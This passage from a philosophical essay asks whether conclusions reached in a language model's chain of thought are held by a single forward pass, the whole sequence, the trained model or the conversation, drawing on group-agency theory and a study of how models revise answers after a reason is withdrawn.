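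A defender of the sequence could instead deny that the last pass holds the conclusion. In an analogous case, twenty people stand in a line, each with a number. The first writes her number on a slip of paper and passes it on. Each person after her adds their own number to the one on the slip, writes down the total and passes it on. They know nothing else about the exercise. The last person writes 412, but he doesn't believe that the twenty numbers add up to 412, because he doesn't know that there are twenty numbers or that he is last. The last pass in the idealised permutation network is in a similar position. It does the same thing as every earlier pass, and its output is the final order of the list only because it comes last.

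This version is better because the last pass no longer holds the conclusion, but it doesn't follow that the whole sequence does. Nobody would say the line of people believes the total is 412, and somebody who knows what the slip is for still has to read it. Deployed models also differ from the idealised network because they usually end with a sentence that answers the question, and the pass that completes that sentence can access the question itself through attention.

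Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, raise a more general doubt. They argue that we cannot reliably infer a degree of belief in a proposition from the probability of some tokens. A pass may give "Yoko" a probability of 90 per cent without being 90 per cent confident of anything about Yoko Ono. If they are right, perhaps the last pass has no attitude either. But that would not support attributing attitudes to the whole sequence, because its text comes from the same probabilities.

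### From inference to belief

The premise that whatever draws an inference holds the attitudes in it is too strong. A proof that the square root of 2 is irrational starts by supposing that this root equals a fraction. A model that writes out the proof draws several conclusions from the supposition and then rejects it. At most, whatever draws a conclusion outright, rather than for the sake of argument, believes that conclusion.

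In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) reject even this. They point out that reasoning models solve problems by imitating a person thinking out loud, trying out and revising the steps they have written. They argue that this simulation is itself a form of reasoning because it solves problems and can produce new information. They think the description "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that recombine words by chance without understanding them, no longer fits reasoning models. Yet they also hold that these models don't know or understand anything in the demanding sense that involves mental states, so on their view a system can reason without believing anything.

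Simulating a calculation seems to amount to performing it, since a simulated multiplication gives a real product, unlike a simulated storm, which produces no rain. It is much less clear whether simulating belief also produces belief.

Their proposal exposes a dilemma for the argument about sequences. If inference requires belief by definition, then anything that infers has beliefs, but the response to the altered carry no longer proves that the sequence infers, because a system without beliefs could respond the same way. If inference only means moving from some contents to others by a general procedure, the experiment is good evidence of inference, but inference doesn't imply belief. Either way, the argument needs separate evidence that a chain's conclusions behave as beliefs do.

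A useful standard comes from the philosopher B. Scot Rousse, who says that taking a stand on how things are includes forming a commitment, keeping it over time, detecting conflicts and revising it in light of reasons. Rousse is describing reflective self-consciousness, which is more than most beliefs require. Still, we expect a belief to last for a while, guide what its holder does and give way to good evidence against it.

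A written conclusion lasts as long as it remains in the model's context. This may be only a few minutes, but people also have beliefs that short-lived, such as a belief about where they just put down a cup. A written conclusion can also guide later output, as the running totals did in the grid problem, though silent corrections show that it doesn't always.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests how models respond when they lose a reason for their answer. In one task, a model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Suppose A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B, and the researchers then withdraw the priority. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In other cases, a different candidate has the highest score, and the model should switch.

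| How the model gave its second answer | Correct when the answer should change | Correct when it should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 93.1% | 46.7% |
| After brief written reasoning | 91.8% | 74.5% |

(These are averages over ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They almost never got the first answer wrong.)

A model that always dropped the candidate who had lost priority would do very well in the first column and score zero in the second. The immediate answers look like a mixture of this habit and real reconsideration. Written reasoning reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and some of it made the same mistake explicitly by comparing only the other two candidates. On two sets of logic problems, models were right in only 31 and 29 per cent of the cases where the answer should stay the same, and in 54 and 41 per cent after written reasoning. When models answered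 immediately, telling them to review the remaining evidence first raised their accuracy in such cases by only about 3 percentage points on average.

So written steps make a model's answers more like beliefs in one important respect, which gives some support to the view that the whole sequence holds attitudes. But the models in this study always gave their first answer immediately, so the results show how well a chain of thought can revise an immediate answer, not how well a model revises a conclusion it reached through a chain. The models were also much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. An earlier project, *Measuring Beliefs of Language Models During Chain of Thought*, tried to track changes of belief within the chain but couldn't measure them in older models that had no training in reasoning.

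Gottlieb and colleagues make an argument that would rule out such beliefs. They hold that any standing beliefs a model has are encoded in its weights. Since the weights don't change during a conversation, nothing a user types can become a belief. They conclude that language models, if they think at all, only associate one idea with another. For example, someone who once got sick after eating a fish may feel ill whenever she smells it, even after learning that the fish was not to blame. Repeated experience can weaken such an association, but reasons can't. Gottlieb and colleagues think training changes a model in the same way, and that a conversation doesn't give it reasons of its own to change its mind.

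By the same argument, a conclusion reached in a chain couldn't be a belief, because it isn't in the weights either. The argument is plausible for what a model believes in every conversation, such as that Paris is in France, but less plausible for what a particular conversation has established. A driver who hears on the radio that a bridge is closed takes another road for that reason, whether or not she remembers it the next day.

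Such states might also be found in a model's activations, its temporary internal states while it processes a text. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that activations can represent the world truly or falsely. Activations change with the text even though the weights don't. Gottlieb and colleagues mostly discuss the underlying model rather than its many running instances and hope that the difference doesn't matter, but it matters a great deal for conclusions reached in a chain.

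### A chain compared with a voting group

Even if a sequence can have beliefs, the analogy with List and Pettit's groups holds only if the sequence's judgments differ from those of its parts. The clearest comparison is with the company whose employees vote on three premises and thereby accept, as a group, a pay sacrifice that each of them rejects.

| | The company | The chain about *Imagine* |
|---|---|---|
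| What each part contributes | A verdict on every premise | One fact or one step |
| The premises | Two employees accept each one, and the third rejects it | One pass supplies each fact, and no pass rejects it |
| The conclusion | Every employee rejects it | No pass rejects it, and the last one asserts it |
| The whole | Accepts the conclusion | Asserts the conclusion |

In a completed two-hop inference, the passes contribute different propositions that fit together. The inference is therefore not a discursive dilemma like the employees' case, where the employees disagree about the same propositions and a rule turns their votes into a verdict they all reject. List and Pettit's impossibility theorem doesn't apply either, because it concerns members who each have a complete set of judgments on the same agenda, and the pass that retrieves Lennon's name needn't involve any judgment about his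 marriage.

The theorems and the two-hop experiments show that the chain can answer questions that none of its passes could answer unaided, but not that it makes judgments that differ from those of its passes. A whole can do either without the other. The crew of the *Palau* can fix a position that no sailor could have fixed alone, but the plotter agrees with the result. The company's decision departs from the view of every employee, but any employee could have reached it by counting the votes.

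Cutting a chain of thought short often changes the answer to an algebra problem, so in a sense many of the earlier passes support a different answer from the whole sequence. But the last passes support the sequence's answer, so this looks more like a person changing her mind than a group overruling its members.

A chain can stay consistent more easily than many groups can, because the record of what it has already accepted is available at every pass. Silent corrections suggest that models don't always use that record well.

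The remaining test was whether attributing a judgment to the whole explains anything that a description of its parts and their connections can't. There is a reasonable case that the chain passes, since someone who knows arithmetic can read the altered multiplication and predict the result without knowing anything about the network's weights. This fits List and Pettit's claim that a group's attitudes aren't readily reducible to those of its members. However, the text is one of the connections between passes, so a description of the parts and their connections already includes it. The prediction also works equally well whether we attribute the carried digit to the sequence or to the pass that uses it next.

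### What a real analogue would look like

To match the company, a chain would have to accept its premises one at a time and then assert a conclusion that the model would reject in any single pass if asked about it directly. This could happen when a model relies on many steps that are probable but not certain. Suppose it writes ten independent claims, each with a probability of 90 per cent, and then a conclusion that is true only if they all are. The conclusion's probability is at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The model has good reason to accept each claim and to reject the conclusion, but its text asserts the conclusion as well as the claims.

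Researchers could test whether a sequence differs from its parts in this way by copying the conversation after each step and asking each copy about the conclusion alone. If every copy rejected the conclusion, including one made just before the last sentence, and the original chain still asserted it, the sequence would differ from its parts much as the company does. No one seems to have run this experiment.

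Sylvan's objection, that a group's belief may consist in a weaker attitude of its members, would still apply. Some pass has to write the chain's conclusion, and a pass that gives the conclusion a high probability could be said to go along with it. Because every token comes from some pass, this weaker attitude will nearly always be available. The exception is when the sampling program picks a token to which the pass gave a low probability. The text may then assert something that no pass favoured, but this is more like a slip of the pen than a judgment by the sequence.

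A group of three chains could reproduce the employees' case exactly. Each chain could consider the pay sacrifice and reject a different premise, and a simple program could then take the majority view on each premise and derive the verdict. But the group's members would be chains rather than passes, and the rule for combining their views would lie outside all of them.

*Group Think* (2025) describes a more closely connected arrangement, in which several chains run at the same time and each new token in one can attend to all the earlier tokens in the others. This would produce a discursive dilemma only if the chains reached opposing conclusions and some procedure then settled on a joint one. Access to one another's reasoning might instead lead the chains to agree. The whole system would also have to meet List and Pettit's other conditions for being an agent.

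### Rival holders of the conclusion

Suppose a model has worked out in writing that Ono is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*. The final forward pass seems to hold this conclusion, but the pass lasts for only one token. It affects later output through the text and the cache, but it ends before any later objection could revise its conclusion. The pass may make a momentary judgment, but it is a poor candidate for holding a belief that lasts and responds to evidence.

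The trained model lasts much longer than a single sequence. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs. On most theories, belief also requires stable dispositions to act. They think questions about representation primarily concern the model, while questions about action concern the chatbot built on it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, according to Millière and Buckner. People regularly say, and mean literally, that these systems answer questions, and Cappelen and Dever argue that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions.

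It makes sense to say that the trained model holds the two facts, since it can supply them in any conversation. It makes less sense to say that it holds the conclusions, because the same model can run in thousands of conversations at once. In one it may conclude from a set of measurements that a bridge is safe, and in another, from different measurements, that the bridge is dangerous. If the trained model held every such conclusion, it would constantly contradict itself, even when nothing had gone wrong in either conversation.

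The running conversation avoids this problem because it keeps the two conclusions separate, and each can guide what the model writes next and be revised in light of later evidence. Beckmann and Butlin's virtual instance is a candidate of this kind. Birch objects that the lasting partner people seem to meet in a conversation is an illusion, because each step is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre. He compares this to seeing a new doctor at every appointment, who doesn't become the previous doctor by reading the notes, however detailed they are.

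The comparison is convincing about companions but less so about beliefs, because a new doctor can read the diagnosis in the notes, accept it and act on it. If Birch is right, a series of short-lived holders may still each take the conclusion from the text and hold it, but none of them is the whole sequence. Chalmers answers such worries with the example of an online shopping cart, which is a single cart even if many machines run it. The example shows that something spread over several machines can persist, but a shopping cart doesn't believe anything, so persistence alone isn't enough for belief.

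The conversation is the best of these candidates, and it is close to being the whole sequence. It would hold a conclusion because the conclusion stays available, guides what follows and can be revised. The same is true of a fact the model retrieved in a single pass, so whether one pass could have reached the conclusion unaided makes no difference to whether the conversation holds it. The argument from inference therefore isn't what makes the conversation a good candidate.

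The model's use of "I" doesn't settle the choice between these candidates. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training with five self-conceptions, in which "I" refers to the model's weights, a single instance, the model family, a goal or a preference. If developers can train a model to identify with any of these, what it says about itself is weak evidence of what, if anything, holds its beliefs.

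Perhaps nothing holds these attitudes. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call people "inflationists" if they think at least some everyday talk of mental states is warranted for language models, and call their opponents "deflationists". *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* takes the deflationist side, treating a model as a function from a text to the probabilities of the next token and attributing its apparent reasoning to statistical regularities. That description of the function is accurate, but it also fits a transformer that composes permutations correctly at every length, so it can't show that a model isn't using a general procedure. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that because a system was trained to predict tokens, it does nothing else.

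Deflationists have a better argument in the principle Moen uses against group minds, that we should attribute no more rationality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. To explain the answer about *Imagine*, we need only say that the network retrieved a name and wrote it into the text, and that a later pass used that name to retrieve another. A conversation in which the model defends a conclusion for an hour, plans around it and gives it up when the user finds an error is harder to explain without mentioning beliefs. But those beliefs would belong to the conversation, and some of them might have formed in a single pass.
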